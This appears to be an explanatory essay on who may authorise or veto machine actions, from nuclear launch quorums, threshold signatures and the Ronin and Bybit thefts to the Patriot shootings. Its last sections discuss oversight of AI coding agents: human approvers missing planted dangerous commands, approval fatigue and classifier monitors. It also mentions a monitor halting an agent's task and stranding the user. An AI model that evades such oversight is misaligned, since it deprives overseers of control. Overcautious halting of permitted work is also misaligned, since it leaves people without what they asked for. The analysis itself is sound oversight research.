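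The usual way to tie an order to a person is a *hardware token*, a small device that stores a secret key and signs an order only when its owner touches it or enters a PIN. An intruder on the operator's computer can't copy the key, but may still be able to show the operator one order on the screen and send the token a different one to sign, unless the token has its own display. The operator may also not have the token at hand in an emergency, so tokens suit releases better than stops.

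A token does not prevent misuse when the authorised person has been deceived. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of the officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million). Better cryptography between Arup and the bank would not have prevented the transfers, because the instructions came from an authorised person using genuine credentials.

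Impostors have since begun imitating government officials too. In May 2025 the FBI warned of text messages and AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior American officials. That July the State Department told its embassies that someone had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress.

An operator should therefore treat an order from a familiar voice or face as only a request, and confirm some other way that it is authorised. The simplest way is a *call-back*, in which the operator hangs up and rings the person on a number from the company's own directory. A call-back would very likely have exposed the Arup fraud. It fails if the attacker also controls the second line, for example because both lines run through the same compromised office system.

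Calling back to verify an order takes minutes, so whether the operator acts before or after the call depends on the order. If a caller says that robot 14 is about to hit someone, the operator can stop the robot first and call back afterwards. If the caller asks for a stopped robot to be released, it can stay stopped until the order is confirmed.

A call-back doesn't protect against coercion, because an operator held at gunpoint will answer it and confirm the order. A *duress code* is a second PIN that seems to work normally but silently alerts the control room. But if the robot doesn't move after the code is entered, an attacker standing beside it can guess which PIN the operator used. If it does move, the control room is alerted but the release still goes ahead. Duress codes therefore suit machines that the attacker can't see, or actions that normally involve a delay, such as opening a vault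 that always takes ten minutes to open.

### The right person, the wrong order

A valid credential doesn't show that its holder is willing, competent or acting lawfully. In one of Driscoll's cases, an Air Canada pilot who had just woken up mistook the planet Venus for an approaching aircraft and put the plane into a dive, injuring sixteen people. No check on the pilot's identity or licence would have found anything wrong.

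Machines can detect some dangerous orders by checking the order itself. The Aerospace Corporation guidance calls for spacecraft to accept hazardous commands only when "prerequisite checks are satisfied". A delivery robot could likewise be designed not to start while its sensors detect a hand in the wheel, regardless of who signed the release. But designers have to anticipate each danger, and a rule that usually blocks bad orders may block a necessary one in an unusual situation.

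Deciding whose orders to accept is harder when the authorised person is the danger, as cockpit doors have shown. Airlines fitted reinforced doors after the attacks of September 2001. On many aircraft, crew outside could enter an emergency code to get in, but anyone inside could refuse them entry, which was meant to keep out a hijacker who had forced the code from a flight attendant. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight used this function to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

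In slides on Honeywell's work for NASA, Driscoll asks whether a system on the aircraft or a crew on the ground should be able to override the cockpit in such a case. An override would also be useful when pilots collapse. Britain recorded 36 incapacitated crew members in 2004 and 32 in 2009. An incapacitated crew would not oppose the takeover, but a suicidal pilot could resist it, so either the cockpit or the override must have final authority.

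Driscoll argues that the same party must have final authority in every situation. If the pilots had it on normal flights and the ground crew had it in emergencies, whoever decided whether there was an emergency would hold the real authority. To override a rogue pilot, the ground crew would therefore have to be able to override every pilot. A forged order or a rogue member of the ground crew could then crash an aircraft flown by trustworthy pilots. Driscoll thinks a ground crew might be more likely to go rogue than pilots, since its members would not die in the crash, and they could bring down more than one aircraft.

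If the ground could only order the aircraft to land itself at the nearest suitable airport, a forger could do much less with a stolen key. But a pilot who wants to crash can also shut off fuel, lower the landing gear at speed or pull circuit breakers, and the override would have to block all of these actions. Some of these controls have no setting that is always safe. A circuit breaker, for example, must be open during a short circuit, which could start a fire, and closed when it feeds a critical system. The override would therefore need control over the fuel, landing gear and electrical systems, and anyone who captured it would gain the same control.

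Driscoll also considers requiring two independent ground crews, each with its own link, to agree before they can override the cockpit. One rogue could then not override it alone. But the airline would have to pay two ground crews to replace one flight crew, and if either ground crew lost its link, neither could intervene.

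## How many people should have to agree?

Two officers staff each launch centre for America's Minuteman missiles, and neither can launch a missile alone. Their safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. The safe holds the launch keys and the *sealed authenticators*, envelopes that contain codes. When a launch order arrives, both officers compare the code in the order with the code in an envelope. If both accept the order, they turn their keys at the same moment, in keyholes too far apart for one person to reach both.

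This *two-person rule* is a quorum of two out of two. A pair in another launch centre then has to do the same before any missile can launch. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, count ten people in control of a squadron of 50 missiles and point out that two "votes" are enough to launch. The ten sit in five centres, so a vote presumably means one pair turning its keys. Four officers can therefore launch if they form two complete pairs, which is true of only ten of the 210 possible groups of four.

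Besides the keys, the crew needs an unlock code that arrives with the order. A *permissive action link* puts a similar lock on the weapon itself, which will not arm until somebody enters the right code. It is mainly meant to make a stolen or captured bomb useless. On silo and submarine missiles, staff unlock this device before they fit the warhead, so after that the protection comes from the crews and the code sent with the order.

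President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. The military resisted them for years, partly because a malfunction could disable warheads in a crisis. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Minuteman force, reportedly kept all its codes at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried that codes would not reach its crews in time. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used that code to enable a Minuteman.

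### What the crew cannot check

A crew can use the codes to check whether an order is authentic, but not whether it is wise. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

In *Loose cannons*, the former launch officer Blair (2020) describes a night in October 1973 when crews received an emergency message to get ready to fire. Blair and a crewmate took out their keys and codes and waited. President Nixon had gone to bed, and a group of officials had raised the alert without him, but the crew had no way to find this out. The military, not the president, holds the launch codes, so in Blair's view a crew could not tell a launch order that the president had approved from one that somebody else had sent with the right codes.

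The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and military advisers must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of about 250 ground, air and space systems that support the president in exercising that authority. Adding a third officer with a third key to each launch centre would make a rogue launch harder, but it would not stop a reckless order, because the third officer would be checking the same code as the other two.

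A quorum meant to stop reckless orders has to include people who can judge the decision. Under one proposal that Blair discusses, the defence secretary would confirm that an order to use nuclear weapons first came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair prefers a stronger version, in which senior members of Congress would have to approve first use and the two cabinet members would then judge whether it was useful as well as legal. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter would require the next two people in line for the presidency to agree to any use of nuclear weapons. If the command centre could not reach them, the president would regain sole authority. That exception keeps the system usable during an attack, but it also gives anyone who wants the president to be able to order a launch alone a reason to cut communications with those two people.

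If missiles are already incoming and the plan is to fire before they land, the president has about six minutes to decide. Blair doubts that requiring more people to agree would help then, because everyone would be equally short of time and information. The case for a quorum looks much better for a first strike, which has no such deadline, because an hour's delay would rarely matter and a bad decision could not be undone.

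The number of people who must agree can also fall during a war. A president who fears losing contact might release a universal code that unlocks every missile. Blair and colleagues warn that crews could then launch further strikes without another order from the president. Issuing new codes often takes a day at a missile base, and some submarines would need days or weeks just to get back to port.

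### Three ways to share a key

Suppose the delivery company requires approval from any three of its five managers to release a stopped robot. The simplest method is *separate signatures*. Each manager has a secret key, and the robot stores the five matching public keys and waits for valid signatures from three managers. There is no master key to steal, and the robot's log shows who agreed. But when a manager leaves, the company has to update the list of keys on every robot, and anyone who can change that list can replace the managers' keys with their own.

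The alternative is to split one key among several people. Early locks for nuclear weapons did this crudely, as did some destruct codes for test missiles. In one type of lock, two people each knew three numbers of a five-number combination, including the middle one, which they shared, so either of them had only two left to guess.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a secret so that someone with too few of the pieces learns nothing about it. The paper opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need one lock for each possible group of five, to keep that group out. That would take 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

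Shamir replaced the padlocks with geometry. Two points fix a straight line, while a single point leaves its slope open. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the line, called a *share*. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means dividing by the prime and keeping only the remainder. With the prime 17, the secret 11 and a randomly chosen slope of 5, the line is

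$$f(x) = 11 + 5x \pmod{17}.$$

The three shares are $f(1) = 16$, $f(2) = 21$, which leaves 4, and $f(3) = 26$, which leaves 9. Any two of them recover the secret:

- Shares 1 and 2 differ by $4 - 16 = -12$, which is 5 modulo 17. One step back from 16 gives $16 - 5 = 11$.
- Shares 2 and 3 differ by $9 - 4 = 5$. Two steps back from 4 gives $4 - 10 = -6$, which is 11.
- Shares 1 and 3 differ by $9 - 16 = -7$, or 10, over two steps. The slope is again 5, and the secret again 11.

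Someone who knows only that the first share is 16 learns nothing about the secret. It could be 0 with a slope of 16, 1 with a slope of 15, and so on through all 17 possibilities, which are equally likely. To require three people instead of two, the company would use a parabola instead of a line. In general, a quorum of $m$ needs a polynomial of degree $m - 1$. Real keys need a prime far larger than 17.

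The company can change the shares without changing the secret. If it draws a new line with slope 9 through the same secret, the shares become 3, 12 and 4. A thief who stole the old first share (16) last year and the new second share (12) this year would combine them and get the wrong secret, 3. Shamir also shows how to weight the votes. With a threshold of three, a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that the president could sign alone and a vice-president could sign with one executive.

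The weakness is that somebody has to put the key back together to use it. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key. Between cheques the machine holds nothing secret. But a thief who had tampered with the machine could make it keep the key the next time three executives used it, and could then sign cheques without them.

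*Threshold signatures* remove that moment. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies one such method. It produces a Schnorr signature, which contains a number of the form $r + cs$, where $s$ is the secret key, $r is a fresh random number, and $c$ depends on the message. Holders of Shamir shares can each compute part of $cs$ and add the parts together without anyone learning $s$.

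In the earlier example, the secret is twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's, since $32 - 4 = 28$, which leaves 11 when divided by 17. If $c = 3$, the first holder computes $3 \times 2 \times 16 = 96$, which leaves 11, and the second computes $3 \times (-4) = -12$, which is equivalent to 5. These add up to 16, which matches $c$ times the secret, since $3 \times 11 = 33$ also leaves 16. Each holder also adds a random number to their part, because otherwise whoever collected the parts could divide by $c$ and work out the shares.

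FROST takes two rounds. In the first, the signers commit to their random numbers, and in the second they send their parts of the signature to a coordinator, who adds them up. The finished signature looks like one from a single signer, so a robot that already checks ordinary signatures of a compatible type needs no new software. The signature also does not reveal which three managers took part, so an investigator would have to rely on the coordinator's records.

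| Method | Who ever holds the whole key? | What the robot stores | Does the signature show who agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | There is no whole key | Five public keys and the rule | Yes |
| Shamir sharing | Whoever creates the shares, then the device that rebuilds the key | One public key | No |
| FROST, keys from a dealer | The dealer, during set-up | One public key | No |
| FROST, keys generated jointly | Nobody | One public key | No |

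Connolly and colleagues let the user choose between a dealer and joint generation. For security, they assume an attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold. For the robots, separate signatures are probably the better default, because after an accident the company will want to know who approved the release. FROST suits equipment whose verifier accepts only one key and is hard to update.

### The odds of theft and absence

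A quorum can fail because a thief has too many keys or because too few honest people turn up. Let $s$ be the chance that an attacker obtains any given key during a year, and $a$ the chance that its holder is absent when needed. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker captures an $m$-of-$n$ quorum is

$$P_{\text{capture}} = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} s^k (1-s)^{n-k},$$

and the chance that enough holders are available is

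$$P_{\text{available}} = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} (1-a)^k a^{n-k}.$$

The table uses invented figures of 5% for theft and 10% for absence.

| Quorum | Capture | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

The missile crews' two-out-of-two rule makes theft much harder but absence more of a problem. The 2-of-3 quorum handles both theft and absence better than a single key, and 3-of-5 handles both better than 2-of-3. Shamir recommended $n = 2m - 1$ pieces, where $m$ is the threshold, for this reason. With five shares and a threshold of three, the company can still use the key after losing any two shares, and thieves who steal only two cannot use it.

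Spare members reduce the conflict between blocking forged orders and letting genuine ones through, but they add to the company's salary costs and take up staff time. If five managers answer their phones after 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30 minutes, a 3-of-5 quorum takes 4 minutes and a 5-of-5 quorum takes 30.

Stolen keys also accumulate. If the company never changes its keys, the chance that a thief has any given one rises from 5% after one year to about 14% after three, and the chance that the thief has at least three of the five, enough for a quorum, rises to 2.3%. Renewing the shares every year, which makes old ones useless, keeps the chance of a stolen quorum over three years to about 0.35%.

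These figures assume independence, and even an unlikely common cause can change them greatly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event exposes all five keys, perhaps because the managers keep them on laptops that the same department maintains. The chance that an attacker captures the 3-of-5 quorum then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures would only lower it to 1.0%, and would cut availability from 99.1% to 59%. The company would do better to move at least three of the keys to other kinds of device, because three keys left on the laptops would still be enough for a quorum.

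### One to stop, three to restart

A rule that requires $m$ of $n$ members to approve an action also lets any $n - m + 1$ members block it, because only $m - 1$ are then left to approve. Three refusals block a release under a 3-of-5 rule, two block it under 4-of-5, and under 5-of-5 a single manager can keep the robot parked indefinitely. Shamir saw the threshold as something to tune, since a group in which every member has a veto can end up paralysed.

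When the order is to stop, refusals instead keep the machine moving. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the stop fails if three managers are asleep, bribed or out of range. Even if every manager answers, the robot from the earlier example travels 360 metres in the four minutes it takes to reach the third manager.

If any one of the five can order a stop, someone will almost always be available to do it. All five are away at once only one time in 100,000, if their absences are independent. But an attacker now needs just one key, and the chance of obtaining at least one in a year is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The chance of a forged stop is lower, since not every thief will use the key. For a delivery robot on a wide pavement, a 23% chance of a stolen key is probably tolerable.

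Where stopping is itself dangerous, requiring two of five people to agree to a stop lowers the exposure to 2.3%, and at least two will still be available 99.95% of the time. But the first person to see the danger then has to find a second and persuade them. That could be acceptable for a satellite, but hardly for a machine that has caught someone's arm.

Stopping and restarting can therefore have different quorums, and for the robots, one manager to stop and three to restart seems about right. But if any manager can stop the robot again as soon as three others release it, each of the five can in effect veto the release, and the 3-of-5 rule behaves like 5-of-5. A thief with one stolen key could also block the release. The company could let any four managers together suspend the fifth's stop key. An attacker with four keys could then suspend the last honest manager's stop key, but would already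 have enough keys to release the robot.

Common causes can also block stops. If all five managers send their orders through one server that is down 1% of the time, the chance of a missed stop is about 1%, not one in 100,000. A second route to the robot would lower that chance, which adding a sixth manager would not do.

### Five signatures from one break-in

In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from the Ronin bridge. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* puts the loss at over $625 million. The bridge held customers' deposits on the Ethereum network while they used matching funds on Ronin, a network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. Withdrawals required signatures from five of nine computers called validators.

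If the keys were independent, the chance of capturing five of the nine at the 5% theft rate would be about one in 30,000. But Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators. The attackers deceived one of its employees, got into its systems and gained access to all four, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022).

The attackers got the fifth signature from the validator of the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help with more traffic than it could handle, and the DAO let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and three months later the attackers used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems. The other people in Ronin's quorum approved nothing, whereas in the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, real signers misunderstood what they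 were approving.

Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a customer could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The signatures were valid, and the company had no proper system for spotting large outflows. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the threshold was five because some validators kept falling behind the network. With a higher threshold, slow machines would have delayed genuine withdrawals. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine. If each validator were unavailable 10% of the time, the chance that enough were available to approve a withdrawal would fall from 99.9% to 77%, so the company was accepting considerable delay until it could add more validators.

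Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause, and the company set a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. That diagnosis seems only partly right, because the attackers exploited the fact that five signatures were within reach of one company's computers. Having 100 validators under one company would be no safer than having a single key, whereas nine under separate organisations would have been much harder to capture.

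### Counting independent parties

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a method for finding this kind of weakness in advance. They work for a Chinese security company, Havenlon. Their basic unit is the *trust domain*, a set of components that share an administrator, an owner of the keys, a source of updates or some other point at which one compromise would affect them all. The aim is to find the smallest groups of trust domains that can make an action happen. In shortened form, the method goes like this:

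1. Choose one exact action, such as releasing robot 14.
2. List everything that contributes to it and who controls each part, including anyone who can update, recover, override or disable a part.
3. Treat parts under common control as one domain.
4. Trace every route to the action, including routes that begin with an update or a password reset.
5. Write down the domains that each route needs, and cross out any list that contains a shorter one.
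6. Check whether the supposed veto lies on every route.

Applied to Ronin, and assuming that separate organisations ran the five validators outside Sky Mavis, the method gives these results.

| Situation | Smallest groups that could approve a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| On paper | Any five validators |
| Counting organisations | Sky Mavis and any one other; or the five others together |
| With the old permission still active | Sky Mavis alone; or the five others together |
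| Threshold of eight, permission revoked | Sky Mavis and any four others |

Ronin's five-signature rule thus required only two organisations to agree from the start, and the forgotten permission reduced that to one. Raising the threshold to eight was an improvement, but it also gave Sky Mavis a veto, because any eight signatures had to include at least three of the company's four. The protection also depended on who could change the threshold. If Sky Mavis could raise it without anyone else's consent, it could perhaps lower it too, and so could anyone who broke into its systems.

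In this framework, a veto applies to a particular route. At Ronin, the money would still have gone even if all four outside organisations other than the Axie DAO had refused to sign. To find out whether a check is independent of another party, Wu and colleagues test whether that party can change the rule, supply everything the check accepts, or switch the check off. They also test whether any route avoids the check.

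In one of the paper's examples, a company requires two of three approvers to agree to a payment, but a single identity service can recover all three accounts. Whoever runs that service can produce two approvals, so the three approvers amount to one domain. If the recovery administrator has the same 5% chance of being compromised as everyone else, the chance of capturing the 2-of-3 quorum rises from the earlier 0.7% to 5.7%, slightly worse than the 5% for a single key that nobody can recover. The company still needs a way to replace a lost key, but it could require two people for that as well.

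Wu and colleagues also applied the method to their own company's signing product. Normally, five domains have to contribute to a signature. But one of them could replace the certificates that identify two of the others without any separate approval, which reduced the number needed to three. The finding is more persuasive because it reflects badly on their employer, but it applies to a particular version of the code and assumes that separate parties control the five domains. Their other cases are constructed examples, and they did not record how long an analysis takes, so it is hard to say whether one would be practical for an ordinary company.

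The larger limitation is that the method counts only the powers somebody has listed. At Ronin, the arrangement with the DAO had officially ended, so an analyst who asked the staff which permissions were in use might well have left it out. To find it, the analyst would have needed to check the list of permissions that the DAO's validator still accepted.

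## Do the people holding the veto know what they are deciding?

A valid signature shows what a device signed, not what its owner saw on the screen. If a compromised terminal displays "stop robot 14" but sends the operator's token a release command to sign, every check succeeds and the robot starts moving. Thieves exploited this weakness at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and a rule requiring several signatures did not stop them.

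### How Bybit's staff signed away a wallet

Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay off the internet. Moving money out required at least three signatures, which staff collected through a web page from another company, Safe. On 21 February they set out to make a routine transfer to one of the exchange's more accessible wallets.

According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the web page then apparently showed each signer the intended transfer, but their signing devices received an order to replace the program controlling the wallet. Once three people had signed, the attackers' program took over and the attackers emptied the wallet. Rivas and colleagues, who work for the security firm NCC Group, put the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit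 Hack* (2025) gives a rounder figure in its title.

The false display came from Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) quotes an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, which found altered code from Safe's web page on every machine that Bybit had used to start and sign the transfer. Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit. The attackers had got into a Safe developer's computer and changed the page's code. The change took effect only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the attackers' own. Two minutes after the theft, they restored the clean version.

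Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said that all the signers had seen the correct address, which explains why three approvals gave no more protection than one. The signers kept their keys, and the attackers only had to falsify the page that all the signers were reading. At Ronin, by contrast, a single break-in yielded several keys.

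The signers had a second display because they kept their keys in hardware wallets, small devices that show an order on their own screen before signing it. But they approved the order without checking its full details there, according to an expert cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

Checking might not have helped much. Some hardware wallets can't display this kind of order in readable form, so the owner has to approve it without being able to read it, which is called *blind signing*. Others list its fields, but the most important one would have appeared as a long string of characters. Another field did show that the wallet would run outside code instead of making a simple payment. An expert who looked closely could have caught that, although Bybit had approved a legitimate order of the same type in January.

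Two other protections were missing. Safe's server seems to have accepted signatures that didn't match the transfer filed with them, and Safe has since added a check for this. Rivas and colleagues think a service that compared each order with rules about what the wallet normally does might have prevented the theft, but Bybit didn't have one. Such a service would have to run before the last person signs, because once an order has enough valid signatures, anyone can submit it and the wallet will execute it.

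### A second screen

*Display integrity* means that what the approver sees matches what the machine will do. The usual protection is an independent display, such as a token with its own screen that describes the data the token is about to sign.

It is easy to show a person what a delivery robot's order will do, because the order has only a handful of fields. Bybit's wallet could run almost any program, and the signing standard it used has no way to translate an order nested inside another order into plain language. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only make payments. The device could then have shown the amount and destination, and no order could have replaced the wallet's program. A stop-only channel has the same advantage, because everything it can do can be described in one line.

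Readable orders can still mislead. Few people can recognise a 40-character address, so a device may show a name such as "warm wallet" instead, but anyone who can edit the list of names can give that name to a thief's address. The second display adds little if its software comes from the same supplier as the first, so it would be safer for at least one signer to use a different program on a different machine.

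Signers also have to compare the two displays. If each of three signers does so half the time, independently of the others, at least one of them checks in seven cases out of eight. In practice, each may skip the comparison because they assume the other two are making it.

Even a perfect display shows the approver only the order. The token can correctly show "release robot 14" while a mechanic's hand is in the robot's wheel, so the approver also needs a recent picture of the robot.

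Approvers also need to know what a refusal will do. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, imagine an AI agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and is then asked for the tenant's complete bank history. A security monitor correctly halts the process, and the tenant loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy, but the monitor halted the process without giving anyone that choice.

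### How long does a veto take?

A veto works only if the person can finish it before the action becomes irreversible. If $T$ is the time left, the condition is

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{authenticate}} + t_{\text{transmit}} < T.$$

Suppose robot 14 proposes a shortcut across a tram line and will set off in 60 seconds unless somebody vetoes it. Once it is on the rails, stopping it only makes things worse, so $T$ is 60 seconds. The times below are invented, and in the last column the second approver starts after the first finishes.

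| Step | One approver | Two approvers in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 5 s | 10 s |
| Understand the situation | 20 s | 40 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 20 s |
| Authenticate | 8 s | 16 s |
| Transmit | 2 s | 4 s |
| Total | 45 s | 90 s |

One approver would finish with 15 seconds to spare, but two approvers acting in turn would finish half a minute late. Alerting both at once helps, but the order still has to wait for the slower one unless either can veto the crossing alone.

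The single approver can easily run out of time. If robot 9 sends a message just before robot 14 does, the operator spends about 43 seconds on robot 9's message and then has 17 seconds left for robot 14's, which takes 45. A designer who measures response times when few messages are arriving will miss this problem.

The best remedy is often to stop first and think afterwards. If the operator can hold the robot with one press and no login, noticing, pressing and transmitting might take nine seconds. The operator can then spend ten minutes studying the map, and a second person can join in before anyone releases the robot. This works because a robot waiting on the pavement does no harm. It may not work for a crew that believes a missile is about to hit it, because waiting may be the deadliest choice.

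### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

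During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Tornado did not answer an automatic radio query used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

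A person made that decision, but most of what the person needed to know was missing or wrong:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used.
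- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

The British inquiry calls this last condition "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it was firing automatically. It also found that the crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within its rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

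After this, commanders wanted a second check before anything was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent target, the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

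Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The safeguard added after the first accident had thus turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, without the officer realizing it.

US Central Command's official summary instead said that the command post ordered the launch, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command post had all reported a missile, and each report increased confidence in the others. If interference caused the false track, the second battery may well have repeated the same mistake, much as Bybit's second signature confirmed only that another person had read the same page.

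### When most alarms could be false

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic". It thought the procedure was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

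*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so the two that hit friendly aircraft were 18% of the total. As a share of the 41,000 flights, two shootings is about one in 20,000, which seems low even allowing for the many flights that never came near a battery. If Iraq had fired a hundred times as many missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, about 0.2% of engagements would have hit friendly aircraft. How far a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on the amount of friendly traffic as well as the quality of the radar and software.

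The Army had reason to know from earlier field tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected, but Hawley found that operator training, which consisted largely of rote drills, never covered this. The Army's inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. After the second shooting, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came.

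The Army has since improved Patriot's communications and software, and it teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley doubts this is enough. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and stepping in at the right moment, and with a poorly trained crew, a system meant to have human supervision is in practice fully automatic.

A more recent case shows how little time supervisors can have. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy released its findings a year later, and officials called the incident preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

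Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but almost five minutes passed before the officer on watch for the carrier group gave the order to hold fire. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute. The order might have protected a third jet, which the ship had also targeted, but it came much too late for the other two.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

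People who approve AI agents' actions are in far less danger than a Patriot crew but make many more decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running commands that could do damage. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%.

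An approval rate can't show whether people are reading what they approve. Two users could each approve 970 of 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. One might reject all ten dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, while the other rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all the dangerous ones. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent is proposing better commands or that its users are paying less attention.

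Bhatia and Neuman argue that acceptance rates measure complacency and tolerance of the outcome, and are weak evidence of whether an action matched what the user wanted. A high rate is still a reason to investigate, especially alongside other behaviour. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do not approve everything by reflex. But plans are partly a matter of taste, and people may reject one without seeing any danger in it. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

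To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what, and approving the command did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block a command, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

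Two problems may explain the low human figure. One is *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

Fatigue can't explain why the testers caught so few at the beginning. *Automation bias*, an unwarranted reliance on what a machine recommends, might explain part of it, as it did for the Patriot crews in Hawley's analysis. The testers also had nothing to lose, and someone whose own customer database was at stake would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier.

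Adding reviewers would have a limited effect. If three people each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 36%, and all three would approve the other 64%.

### Fewer decisions, better prepared

One response is to ask people less often and give them more information when they are asked. If a filter flags 89% of dangerous commands and people review only what it flags, they need to catch only 15% of the dangerous commands they see to match the testers, who saw every command. Most people could probably do much better than that with a handful of requests a day instead of hundreds.

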